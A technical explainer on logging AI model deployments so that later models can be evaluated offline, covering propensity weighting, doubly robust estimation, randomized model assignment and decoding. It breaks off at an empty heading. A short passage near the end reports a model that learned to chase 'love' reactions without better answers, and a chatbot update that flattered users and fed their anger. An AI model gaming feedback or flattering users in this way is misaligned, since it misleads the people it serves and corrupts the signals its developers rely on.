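# How to log AI deployments so that later models can be evaluated on the data

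## How a log of one model can test another

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods that use one system's records to estimate how well a different system would perform. Engineers at search, advertising and news companies worked out much of its present form around 2010, building on older work in survey statistics and reinforcement learning. Companies that run assistants built on large language models (programs that write text one small piece, or token, at a time) now face the same problem. They log what users asked, what the model answered and some sign of whether the answer helped. Months later, they have a new model and want to know whether it would serve users better.

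Companies usually compare a new system with the old one by running an A/B test, in which they split users at random, serve each group one of the systems and compare the results. This works, but *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2014) points out that each test runs for days or weeks, takes substantial engineering effort and exposes users to a system that may be worse. A log already exists, and the company can use it to examine any number of candidate models.

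Testing another model on a log is difficult because the log holds outcomes only for the responses that users received. Suppose a user asked about a spreadsheet formula, got three paragraphs and then asked the same question again. The log records that this answer failed, but the user's reaction depended on what the assistant wrote, so nobody knows whether a one-line answer would have worked. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) explains that image classifiers don't have this problem. Engineers can run a new classifier over old images and compare its labels with the correct ones, because the correct label does not depend on the old classifier's output.

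### Terms

The *context* is everything the system received before it responded: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the conversation so far, files and tool results. The *outcome* is whatever the company measures after the response, such as a rating, a retry, a completed task or a grader's label.

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible choice in each context. The choice may be the whole text of a response or a much coarser decision, such as whether to answer at length or which of two models should answer. The *logging policy* is the system that served users while the log accumulated, and the *target policy* is the later system that the company wants to evaluate. Other authors call these the "behavior policy" and the "evaluation policy", as Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) note in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*. The *propensity*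 of a logged choice is the probability that the logging policy gave it in that context.

Record $i$ contains a context $x_i$, a choice $a_i$ and an outcome $r_i$. The logging policy is $\pi_0$, the target policy is $\pi$, and the propensity is $p_i = \pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)$. The goal is to estimate the target policy's value $V(\pi)$, the average outcome it would produce over the same kind of contexts.

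Any formula first requires *overlap*, which means that the logging policy gave some probability to everything the target policy might do. That is, $\pi_0(a \mid x) > 0$ wherever $\pi(a \mid x) > 0$. Without overlap, the log contains no evidence about part of the target policy's behavior.

### Weighting the records

For example, an assistant might give long answers with probability 0.8 and short ones with probability 0.2, whatever the question. Long answers succeed 50% of the time and short ones 70%. In a log of 1,000 records that matches these rates exactly, the 800 long answers include 400 successes and the 200 short answers include 140, so the overall success rate is 0.54.

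The company is considering a target policy that gives short answers 90% of the time. Its true value is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68. The log average of 0.54 is a poor estimate of this value because only 20% of the logged answers are short.

*Inverse propensity weighting* corrects the proportions. It multiplies each outcome by the target policy's probability for the choice, divided by the propensity:

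$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}$$

Each short answer gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and each long answer gets 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. The 140 successful short answers then count as 630, and the 400 successful long ones count as 50. Their sum divided by 1,000 is 0.68, which is the target policy's true value, even though no user has been served by that policy.

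The method works because the weight cancels the propensity. A choice enters the log with frequency $\pi_0(a \mid x)$, and multiplying by the weight $\pi(a \mid x)/\pi_0(a \mid x)$ makes it count with frequency $\pi(a \mid x)$. The method therefore doesn't require knowing why users prefer short answers or predicting when they will.

The propensities must be the actual probabilities of each choice, though. Bottou and colleagues cite a medical study of two kidney stone treatments, each given to 350 patients. A less invasive procedure succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had sent more of the easy cases to the milder procedure, which made it look better than it was. Short answers would look better than they are for the same reason if an assistant saved them for easy questions.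 The weights can correct for this if the log holds the difficulty of each question and the chance of a short answer at that difficulty, but they cannot correct for a cause that nobody recorded. A random draw by the system avoids this problem because the user and the question can influence the draw only through probabilities that the company knows.

Weighting also assumes that a response does not change what users send later. Bottou and colleagues ask how the system would have performed if users and advertisers had not reacted to the change itself. People who get short answers for a month may start asking different questions, and an evaluator cannot detect this from a log of separate interactions. The problem is more immediate within a single conversation, because each response shapes the user's next message.

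### Self-normalization and missing overlap

The example log was tidy. In a real one, luck might produce 220 short answers instead of 200. With the success rates unchanged, inverse propensity weighting now gives 0.742, because there are too many records with the large weight. The *self-normalized* estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

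It gives 0.682. This estimate always stays within the range of the observed outcomes but has a small bias, which shrinks toward zero as the log grows.

The weights can also reveal errors in the log, because they should average about 1 for any target policy if the propensities are correct and overlap holds. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) used this to test a large advertising log in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*. In the example, suppose a bug records both propensities as 0.5. The weights become 1.8 and 0.2 and average 0.52, which reveals the error before anyone looks at outcomes.

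The same test catches missing overlap, which self-normalization can hide. Suppose the assistant had given only long answers. Every record would then have a weight of 0.1, so the average weight would also be 0.1. Plain weighting would give an estimate of 0.05, which is suspiciously low. The self-normalized estimate would be 0.50, which looks reasonable but is only the success rate of long answers.

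Bottou and colleagues handle thin overlap by reporting a range instead of a single number. They set every weight above some limit to zero and then bound what the discarded part could have contributed, given that outcomes lie between 0 and 1. With no short answers in the log, the target policy's value lies somewhere between 0.05 and 0.95, sampling error aside, which is too wide a range to be useful. The company needs to randomize differently when most of the uncertainty comes from thin overlap, but it only needs more of the same data when most comes from ordinary sampling error.

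### Predicting outcomes instead

The *direct method* drops the weights. It fits a model $\hat r(x,a)$ that predicts the outcome of any choice in any context, and averages the predictions over what the target policy would do:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a}\pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)$$

If the model has learned 0.7 for short answers and 0.5 for long ones, the result is again 0.68. Wang's lecture slides, *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild*, say that the direct method has low variance but often a large bias, while weighting has no bias but a high variance when the weights are large. The direct method's bias arises because, as Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) observe in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, people usually fit the model without knowing the target policy, so it may be most accurate for answers that are common in the log but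 that the target policy rarely chooses. Here four fifths of the training records are long answers. If the model predicts 0.6 rather than 0.7 for short answers, the direct method gives 0.59 rather than 0.68. For search engines, Li, Chen and colleagues judged that the errors of the best models of user clicks were probably much larger than the improvements engineers were trying to detect.

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

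$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_{a}\pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

With the faulty prediction of 0.6, the first term is 0.59. The 200 short answers average 0.1 above their prediction, and at a weight of 4.5 that adds 0.09, which brings the estimate back to 0.68. If the propensities are wrong but the predictions are right, the errors $r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)$ average out to zero, so weighting them wrongly doesn't bias the estimate. The table shows how each estimator performs on the example when something goes wrong. The true value is 0.68 in every case.

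| Fault | Inverse propensity weighting | Self-normalized | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| 220 short answers by luck | 0.742 | 0.682 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| Model predicts 0.6 for short answers | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.590 | 0.680 |
| Both propensities recorded as 0.5 | 0.332 | 0.638 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| Wrong model and wrong propensities | 0.332 | 0.638 | 0.590 | 0.626 |

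As the last row shows, the method works only if at least one of the two ingredients is right. A company that randomizes on purpose can make sure the propensities are right by recording them as it makes each choice, which Dudík and colleagues call "perfect logging". They also require that the model not be trained on the records it helps to evaluate, which the company can ensure by splitting the log in two.

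### How much a weighted log is worth

A thousand weighted records carry less information than a thousand plain ones, because a few of them do most of the work. The *effective sample size* expresses the loss as a number of records:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, the weights sum to 200 × 4.5 + 800 × 0.125 = 1,000, and their squares sum to 200 × 20.25 + 800 × 0.015625 = 4,062.5. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 4,062.5, or about 246, so evaluating this target policy from the log is about as precise as trying it on 246 users. The effective sample size would be 1,000 if the target policy were identical to the logging policy, and 200, the number of short answers in the log, if the target policy gave only short answers.

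The formula, which comes from a 1992 technical report by the statistician Augustine Kong, approximates the number of direct trials of the target policy that would match the variance of the self-normalized estimate. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, reconstructed the derivation and found several steps that rarely hold in practice. The approximation works well in this example, where the self-normalized estimate has a standard error of about 0.029 and 246 direct trials would have one of about 0.030. Plain inverse propensity weighting has a standard error of about 0.049 on the same log, equivalent to only about 91 direct trials, but the formula does not distinguish between the two estimates.

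Elvira and colleagues also object that the formula does not use the outcomes, so it gives the same figure for a common event and a very rare one, although the same weighted records may measure the first well and the second very badly. The formula also does not account for missing overlap. In the log with only long answers, every weight is 0.1, and equal weights give an effective sample size of 1,000, the maximum, even though the estimate contains no information about nine tenths of the target policy's behavior. A low figure is therefore good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one is little reason to trust it until someone has also checked the average weight.

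### From news pages to search and advertising

Weighting by inverse probability dates to Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 work on survey sampling. Researchers at Yahoo! developed its use on the logs of web services. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) outlined a simple version, and Li, Chu and colleagues tested it extensively in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010). For ten days in November 2009, the system showed one group of visitors to the Yahoo! front page a featured article picked uniformly at random from a pool of about 20, which produced some 40 million events. To evaluate a new algorithm, the researchers checked, for each event in the log, which article the algorithm would have shown. If it matched the logged article, they kept the event, including whether the visitor clicked.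 Otherwise they discarded the event.

They called this replay. It is a special case of the self-normalized estimator. With 20 equally likely articles and an algorithm that picks one, every weight is either 20 or 0, so the method discards 19 out of 20 events. The remaining events have the same distribution as events from a live run, even for an algorithm that learns as it goes. The researchers checked the method against a group of visitors whom a real algorithm was serving over the same ten days, and the click rates agreed closely on each day.

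In a further comparison, business rules sometimes forced an article onto the page, and the log did not record when. These overrides changed the live click rates by a factor that varied from day to day but was roughly the same for each algorithm. The log could therefore still be used to rank the algorithms, but no longer to predict their actual click rates.

Bottou and colleagues then showed that a system does not need to randomize its whole output. On Microsoft's search engine Bing, an ad needed a minimum score, called the reserve, to appear above the search results. For each page, the system multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. From 22 million result pages collected over five weeks, the researchers estimated how lower or higher reserves would have changed the number of ads, the number of clicks and revenue. A separate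 share of traffic ran with reserves about 18% lower, and its measured results closely matched the estimates. Compared with ordinary traffic, pages with randomized reserves had slightly more ads above the results and no significant difference in clicks or revenue.

The weights in this experiment depended only on the probability of one random number. Everything else that went into the page (the query, the bids, the layout) worked the same way under both policies, so it canceled out of the ratio. The company therefore didn't have to model most of a very complex system, as long as it knew the probability of the number it varied.

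Li, Chen and colleagues applied the same reasoning to spelling correction at a commercial search engine. Someone who types "CCN" may want CNN or may mean exactly what they typed, and a human rater often cannot tell which, but clicks can help. Over a week in late 2013, the engine randomized which corrections it used for a small share of users and logged the probability of each choice, producing about 15 million records. The researchers describe the result as a way to run many A/B tests offline from one log.

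Advertising data also showed the method's main weakness, which is that the weights grow rapidly as the system makes more random choices. Lefortier and colleagues released a log of 103 million banner ads from the advertising company Criteo, each showing between one and six products. The system drew the products one after another, so a banner's propensity is the probabilities of its slots multiplied together. The average inverse propensity was about 12 for banners with one product and about 3.5 billion for banners with six. A language model draws hundreds or thousands of tokens for a single response, and Landesberg and Narayan (2025) found in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that weighting whole responses fails partly for this reason.

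### Three ways to use a log

A company can still *reweight logged responses*, as in the example, if it treats the choice as something coarser than the full text, such as which model answered or which of two instructions the model received. The outcomes then come from real users, but the method needs recorded propensities and overlap.

An evaluator can also *regenerate* responses by having the new model write its own responses to the logged contexts. Landesberg and Narayan point out that standard off-policy evaluation assumes that nobody can run the target policy (here, the new model), whereas language models can easily generate new text and the harder part is finding out how good it is. Regeneration needs no overlap between the two models' responses. But the user who wrote the logged message never saw the new response, so the outcome has to come from a human grader, a prediction, or a judge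 (a language model that scores responses in place of people). That is enough for some questions. OpenAI, for example, uses regeneration to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

A company can also *compare two systems live and keep the record*. It can run an ordinary A/B test or use interleaving, which shows one user output from both systems, together or in turn, and credits the user's actions to the system responsible. In *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) use interleaving to choose candidates for A/B tests. A live comparison needs both systems to exist, so it can't by itself test a future model. But if the company stores each random assignment with its probability,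 it can reweight the resulting log, or regenerate outputs from it, to test the next model.

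## Randomizing which system answers

Suppose an assistant lets users choose between two models, A and B. Half of the tasks are hard. Users believe B is stronger, so they send it 90% of the hard tasks and 10% of the easy ones. They are right. B succeeds on 50% of hard tasks, compared with 40% for A, and on 90% of easy tasks, compared with 80% for A.

In a log of 1,000 tasks, B gets 450 hard tasks and 50 easy ones, and succeeds on 225 + 45 = 270 of them. A gets 50 hard tasks and 450 easy ones, and succeeds on 20 + 360 = 380. A's overall success rate in the log is therefore 76% and B's is 54%, though B's rate is ten percentage points higher on both kinds of task.

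As in the kidney stone problem, difficulty is a confounder, a factor that affects both which model answers and whether the answer succeeds. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) warn of the same mistake when a router (a program that picks a model for each request) sends harder queries to a larger model. Taste can also be a confounder. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries more favorably.

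If the log recorded each task's difficulty, inverse propensity weighting would correct the comparison. B's 225 successes on hard tasks would count as 225 / 0.9 = 250 and its 45 on easy tasks as 45 / 0.1 = 450, which gives the correct 70%. A's corrected rate would be 60%. But companies usually have only an estimate of difficulty. With a classifier that labels 80% of tasks correctly, weighting gives 73% for A and 57% for B, which removes only about a sixth of the error in the gap between the models.

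Logs from an automatic router are easier to correct than logs of users' own choices, because the company knows what information the router had. In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) train new routers on logs that hold one model's outcome per query. They assume that the recorded query accounts for every confounder and that each kind of query had some chance of going to each model (overlap). The overlap assumption fails if the old router sent all hard queries to B.

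Choosing the model by coin flip solves both problems. Each model then gets about 250 hard tasks and 250 easy ones, and the log shows A at 60% and B at 70% without anyone measuring difficulty. Randomizing a small share of traffic also removes the bias, but a smaller share gives a less precise estimate. Jin and Syrgkanis note that these experiments stay small because overriding people's choice of model disrupts their work. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a small experiment can be enough when combined with regenerated responses.

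Replacing A with B on a fixed date is no substitute for randomizing, because the users and their tasks also change over time. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (2018) reports that different people used MILABOT, a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa, at different times of day, on different weekdays and in the holiday season. Its developers therefore tested all their candidate systems at the same time.

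### What a company can randomize

The model is only one of the choices that shape a response. The table compares seven of these choices, and its third column shows how easily the company can know the propensity for each.

| Choice | Number of options | Propensity | Use for a later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Usually two or three at a time | Easy: the share of traffic each version gets | Direct only for policies that still use these versions |
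| System prompt | As many as the staff write | Easy | Limited, since a new model may follow the same prompt differently |
| Reasoning effort (how long the model works before it answers) | A few levels | Easy, unless users set the level | Limited, since a level may mean something else in a new model |
| Router decision | One per available model | Easy if the router draws at random from known probabilities | Direct for a new router over the same models |
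| Retrieval source | A few sources, but a vast number of document lists | Easy for the source, harder for the list | Fair: the new model can read the same documents |
| Tool choice | One per tool, multiplied at every step | Hard if the model picks the tool, easy if the system draws which tools to offer | Fair while the tools stay the same |
| Answer style | Two to five, such as short or long | Easy for the instruction, hard for the resulting text | Good if users' preferences matter more than the model's skill |

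The last column depends on what happens after the random choice. Bing could use its log to test other ad reserves because the rest of the search engine stayed the same. But if a company randomizes short and long answers and then changes the model, the old log shows how users reacted to the old model's short answers, and the new model may write better ones.

A log that randomizes only the model version is even less useful for testing a new model directly. Suppose A and B each answered half the tasks, and a target policy will split traffic evenly between A and a new model, C. A succeeds on 60% of tasks, B on 70% and C on 80%, so the policy's true value is 0.70. Inverse propensity weighting gives 0.30, because it counts A's half and has no answers from C. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in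 recommenders that acquire new items. It groups each new item with similar old ones and uses the old items' data in its place. Using B's data in place of C's raises the estimate to 0.65, which is still too low because C is better than B. A model that predicts the difference between B and C can reduce this error, but only to the extent that its predictions are accurate.

Logged router decisions stay useful for longer, provided the models stay in service. In one setting that *RouterWorld* (2026) studies, a new router learns from the log of an earlier router that picked a model uniformly at random for each task. The log records that model's response, delay and correctness. Developers can use such a log to test any rule for dividing work among those models, including rules devised later.

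When a system draws style instructions at random, evaluators should compare the instructions rather than the style of the answers, because the company knows the probability of each instruction but not of the resulting text. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) imagines an experiment in which some people talk to a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. A therapist might calm the conversation down, while an internet troll would make it worse. Comparing the conversations that turned out civil with those that turned out uncivil would partly compare therapists with trolls. Similarly, an assistant instructed to be brief may still write at length when a question is hard, so the length of an answer partly reflects the difficulty of the question.

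Some changes also affect outcomes much more than others, and larger effects take fewer records to detect. In three live experiments on coding agents, *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) found that changing the model affected users' ratings more than changing the software around it. Changing that software can still have a large effect. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by Microsoft's developers, describes a test that kept the same model but stopped the editor from showing suggestions again after users had ignored them. The number of suggestions each user dismissed fell by 22%.

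### Users, conversations, turns and requests

The *unit of assignment* is whatever gets a single random draw. It can be a user, a conversation, a turn (one user message and the reply) or a request (one call to a model). A coding agent may make many requests within a turn as it reads files and runs tests.

Smaller units make a comparison more precise. For example, suppose 10,000 users each have five conversations of four turns, and each turn has an outcome. That makes $N$ = 200,000 outcomes, but they are not independent, because some users are easier to satisfy than others. If any two outcomes from the same user have a correlation of $\rho$, and each draw covers $m$ turns, the log is worth about

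$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent outcomes. The table uses $\rho = 0.1$, an even split between A and B, and five requests per turn.

| Unit | Independent outcomes | Conversations that B handles throughout | What a user experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 69,000 | 25,000 | The same model for the whole experiment |
| Conversation | 154,000 | 25,000 | A possible change with each new conversation |
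| Turn | 200,000 | 3,125 | A possible change with each message |
| Request | At most 200,000 | Almost none | Possible changes in the middle of a task |

The third column shows the drawback of this precision. To measure how B performs over whole conversations, the company needs conversations that B handled from start to finish. If it draws a model for every turn, the chance that B handles all of a four-turn conversation is only 1 in 16. If it draws for every request, the chance falls to about one in a million. Drawing for every request also doesn't produce more outcomes, because all the requests in a turn share one outcome.

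Small units are also prone to *carryover*, which *A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (2025) defines as the delayed effect of a policy on future outcomes. If A misreads a spreadsheet in the first turn and B answers the second, B may get a bad rating for A's mistake.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured carryover with nine models. One model wrote every reply in a conversation except the last, which a second model wrote. The researchers compared the result with conversations that the second model had written alone. In a test of following instructions that accumulate over three turns, the switch's effect on the second model's success rate ranged from a gain of 13 percentage points, when GPT-5-nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, to a loss of about 8, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from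 GPT-5-nano. The effect was statistically significant in 18 of the 72 pairs, where chance alone would produce about four. The researchers advise companies to log which model wrote each turn.

Real conversations probably have more carryover than this, because a real user who gets a confusing answer will write a different next message. The experiment took its user messages from a fixed script, as did *The Handoff Tax* (2026), another study of one model taking over from another.

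Randomizing single turns is still useful for questions about a single reply, such as whether to ask for clarification or answer at once. Fresh and Shin point out that this randomization breaks part of the link between a user's earlier behavior and the assistant's next message. The result applies only to the turns that the system randomized, so a test on third turns does not show what would happen on first turns.

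A company can also compromise between large and small units by using mostly one system within each large unit. *Designing Multi-Arm Experiments for Global Average Treatment Effects Under Partial Interference* (Offer-Westort and Dimmery, 2021) studies settings for Facebook's video player across 43 million sessions, in which videos competed for the same internet connection. In a worked example, a setting improves the outcome by 0.5 if every video in a session uses it. Mixing three settings equally within each session gives an estimate of 0.4, and using mostly one setting per session gives 0.425. The partly mixed design can have the smallest total error in a moderate sample. But its bias does not shrink as the sample grows, and Offer-Westort and Dimmery recommend assigning whole sessions when the final result needs valid confidence intervals. This suggests that an AI company with millions of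 conversations should usually assign each conversation or user to a single system.

A company can measure whether a model makes people more likely to come back the next week only if it assigns models by user. Assigning them by conversation gives more precision, but a bad experience with one model may influence how a user rates the next. To avoid this, MILABOT's developers, who assigned by conversation, discarded the scores of returning users, so they learned nothing about regular users.

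Sometimes the company can't choose which unit to randomize. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) notes that people under the same business contract must have the same features, so the whole contract has to be the unit. A company may also be unable to recognize a user. Microsoft warns that identifiers stored in browser cookies are unstable, because people can clear their cookies and then land in a different group.

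### Assigning by hash

Assigning users with a hash function is simpler than drawing a random assignment for each user and storing it. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The system joins the experiment's name, or another seed, to the unit's identifier, as in "effort-test.user-20". It hashes this text, scales the result to a number between 0 and 1, and assigns B if the number is below, say, 0.1. To randomize turns, it can hash the conversation's identifier together with the turn number. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) does the same with users and news stories, so that each person sees a random 5% of stories in a different format.

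*Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) lists three requirements for assignment. It must be fast enough for a service that may receive hundreds of thousands of queries per second, independent between experiments, and consistent when users return or the experiment grows. Hashing can meet all three. If the company raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2, everyone who had B keeps it and another tenth of users join them. The propensity of B also changes from 0.1 to 0.2, so each record needs the value that applied at the time. Although the same user always gets the same result, the propensity is still meaningful because the hash is unrelated to what that user asks.

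Each experiment needs its own seed so that its assignments are independent of those in other experiments. Suppose one experiment gives half of users a new model and another gives half of all users a new system prompt. If both use the same seed, everyone with the new model also has the new prompt, and nobody can separate the two effects. With different seeds, each of the four combinations of model and prompt goes to a quarter of users.

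Google's *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (2011) applies this on a large scale. It places experiments in layers and assigns users separately in each layer, so one search can be part of several experiments at once. For experiments that would interfere with each other, the *Layers* documentation from Statsig, a commercial testing service, recommends using the same layer, where each user can be in only one of them.

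Running many experiments at once doesn't have to make the weights large. If a target policy changes the model but leaves the prompt experiment unchanged, the prompt's probability cancels out of the weight. If it changes both, the evaluator must multiply the two propensities.

Counting the users in each group can catch errors in assignment or logging. If 10,000 users should split evenly, each group will usually have between 4,900 and 5,100. A split of 5,200 to 4,800 is four standard deviations from even and almost certainly means that something is wrong, such as one version crashing before it can write to the log. GitHub Copilot's developers checked for this and found no mismatch. They also drew a new random sample of users for each experiment, and warn against multiplying the improvements from successive experiments to get a total, because the users, dates and baseline systems all differed.

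### Requests to leave out

Some requests should not be part of an experiment. A company may want a fixed, tested response when someone mentions suicide, or one of the models may be unable to read a very long file. There can also be legal limits; *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) notes that randomly showing users different prices could amount to price discrimination. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT, which chose among 22 response generators but always gave certain answers priority. If a user asked for its name, for example, the system skipped the selection step and gave a set reply.

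The results still hold for the remaining requests if the system makes these exclusions before the random draw, bases them only on the context, and records each one. An excluded request has a propensity of 1 for the response it got, so evaluators must not treat that response as randomly chosen. The business rules on Yahoo's front page are an example of exclusions that were not recorded.

Exclusions after the draw cause more trouble. Suppose the system randomly assigns 500 tasks each to A and B, but B times out on 100 of its 250 hard tasks, which then go to A. Grouping the records by the model that answered gives success rates of 75% for B and 57% for A. B looks better than its true 70% because it has lost many of its hardest tasks, and A looks worse because it has gained them. Grouping by the model drawn gives 68% for B and 60% for A, and the 68% correctly describes B with A as its backup.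 The log therefore needs to record both the model drawn and the model that answered.

### Public data and published experiments

The best-known public datasets with randomized choices come from recommender systems. Yahoo released records from its front-page experiment. The Open Bandit Dataset, from the Japanese fashion store ZOZOTOWN, contains logs from two policies that ran at the same time, one that chose uniformly at random and one that learned from clicks. Researchers can use one policy's log to estimate how the other performed, then check the estimate against that policy's own log. KuaiRand, from the video app Kuaishou, records several kinds of reaction to randomly chosen videos that the app inserted into people's ordinary feeds.

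In all three, the system chose from a known list of items. All three are good for testing estimators and logging methods, but they cannot show how well those methods work on long written responses. *RouterWorld* gets closer by storing the results of every model on each task and hiding all but one. This imitates a randomized log and makes the right answer available for checking, but correctness on a stored task is not the same as user satisfaction.

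AI companies have published results from their own live experiments, most of which assigned each user to one system. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Meta's chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each test usually gave 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one for a week. Seven of the eight models released this way increased both the number of people using the chatbots and how much they used them. The exception shows why live tests are necessary. A model trained to predict people's preferences favored the new version in 71% of comparisons on user traffic, an unusually high figure, but use per active user fell by 2.9% in the live test.

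Small experiments often leave important questions open. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a test of a customer service assistant on about 2,700 users. The share of responses that sent users to a human agent at their request clearly fell, from 5.6% to 3.1%. The share of problems that users solved without help rose by 5 points, but the confidence interval ran from −2 to +12 points.

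Randomization also can't make up for a poor choice of outcome. In a test with at least a million prompts per model, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) found that the model trained most strongly toward "love" reactions received 28% more of them, but it had also learned to seek them in ways that did not improve its answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that users in a small A/B test seemed to like an update to GPT-4o before its release in April 2025. The new version flattered people and reinforced their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. The test had used ratings and usage patterns, which did not measure this behavior in enough detail.

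A company that keeps the responses from such a test can later grade both groups for flattery, even if nobody had thought of that measure when the test ran. The comparison is still fair because the assignment was random.

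## Greedy decoding and other choices made without chance

A company that draws a model or an instruction at random knows the propensity of that choice, but the system may then generate its text without any randomness. Some systems use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. If nothing else is random, a log from such a system contains no evidence about responses other than the ones it gave.

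### From scores to a token

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again for the next one. Raschka (2026) uses the example "The weather today is cold and", which might continue with "grey" or "overcast". Suppose "windy" is the only other option, and the three logits are 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2. The probability of token $i$ is

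$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is its logit and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A lower temperature favors the leading token, and a higher one makes the three more equal. Halving the temperature, for example, squares each probability before the software rescales them to add up to 1.

The software may also truncate the list. *Top-k* keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and *top-p* keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, which is what a temperature of 0 conventionally means.

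| Setting | "grey" | "overcast" | "windy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 |
| Temperature 1, top-k 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5, then top-p 0.95 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The true propensity is the probability after every adjustment, because that is how often the system emits the token. With the settings in the second-to-last row, the propensity of "overcast" is 0.2. If the log stores the model's unadjusted 0.3 instead, ten such tokens make the propensity of a response about 58 times too high. The order of the adjustments also affects the propensity. If the software applied top-p 0.95 before lowering the temperature, "windy" could still be chosen, with a probability of 0.022.

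The propensity of a whole response is the product of its tokens' propensities. Reasoning models complicate this because they write a long passage of hidden thinking before they answer. The propensity of the answer alone is a sum over all the thinking that could have led to it, which nobody can compute because there are too many possibilities. A lab can record the propensity of the thinking and the answer together, but it must then work out how likely the new model is to write the old model's thinking as well as its answer.

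### What greedy decoding and truncation leave out

Under greedy decoding, every token in the response has a propensity of 1, so the whole response does too, and every other response has a propensity of 0. Inverse propensity weighting can then use a record only to the extent that the new model would write exactly the same text.

Suppose a log holds 1,000 greedy responses, and a new model that also decodes greedily would repeat 100 of them word for word. The matches are mostly answers to simple factual questions, and 90 of them succeeded. Each match gets a weight of 1, and every other response gets 0. Plain weighting estimates the new model's success rate at 0.09, and self-normalized weighting estimates it at 0.90. Neither estimate is reliable, because the true rate on these 1,000 contexts could be anywhere from 9% to 99%, depending on the new model's other 900 responses, which no user has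 seen.

The direct method can still produce an estimate from this log. But each context appears with only one response, so the method has to compare responses across different contexts, and differences in question difficulty can confound its predictions. The doubly robust estimator can't correct the resulting errors, because its correction requires logged outcomes for responses like the new model's.

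Truncation causes a smaller version of the same problem. With top-p 0.99, the software removes up to 1% of the probability at each token, and this adds up over a response. Suppose the target policy is the same model without truncation, and truncation removed the full 1% at each of 200 tokens. Then 87% of the target policy's responses would include at least one removed token, and the log contains none of those responses. If truncation removed only 0.1% each time, the figure would be 18%.

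The effective sample size would not reveal this gap, as in the log with only long answers. In the 1% case, every logged response has a weight of 0.99^200, or about 0.13, and the only sign of the gap is that the weights don't average 1.

### What API callers can set and see

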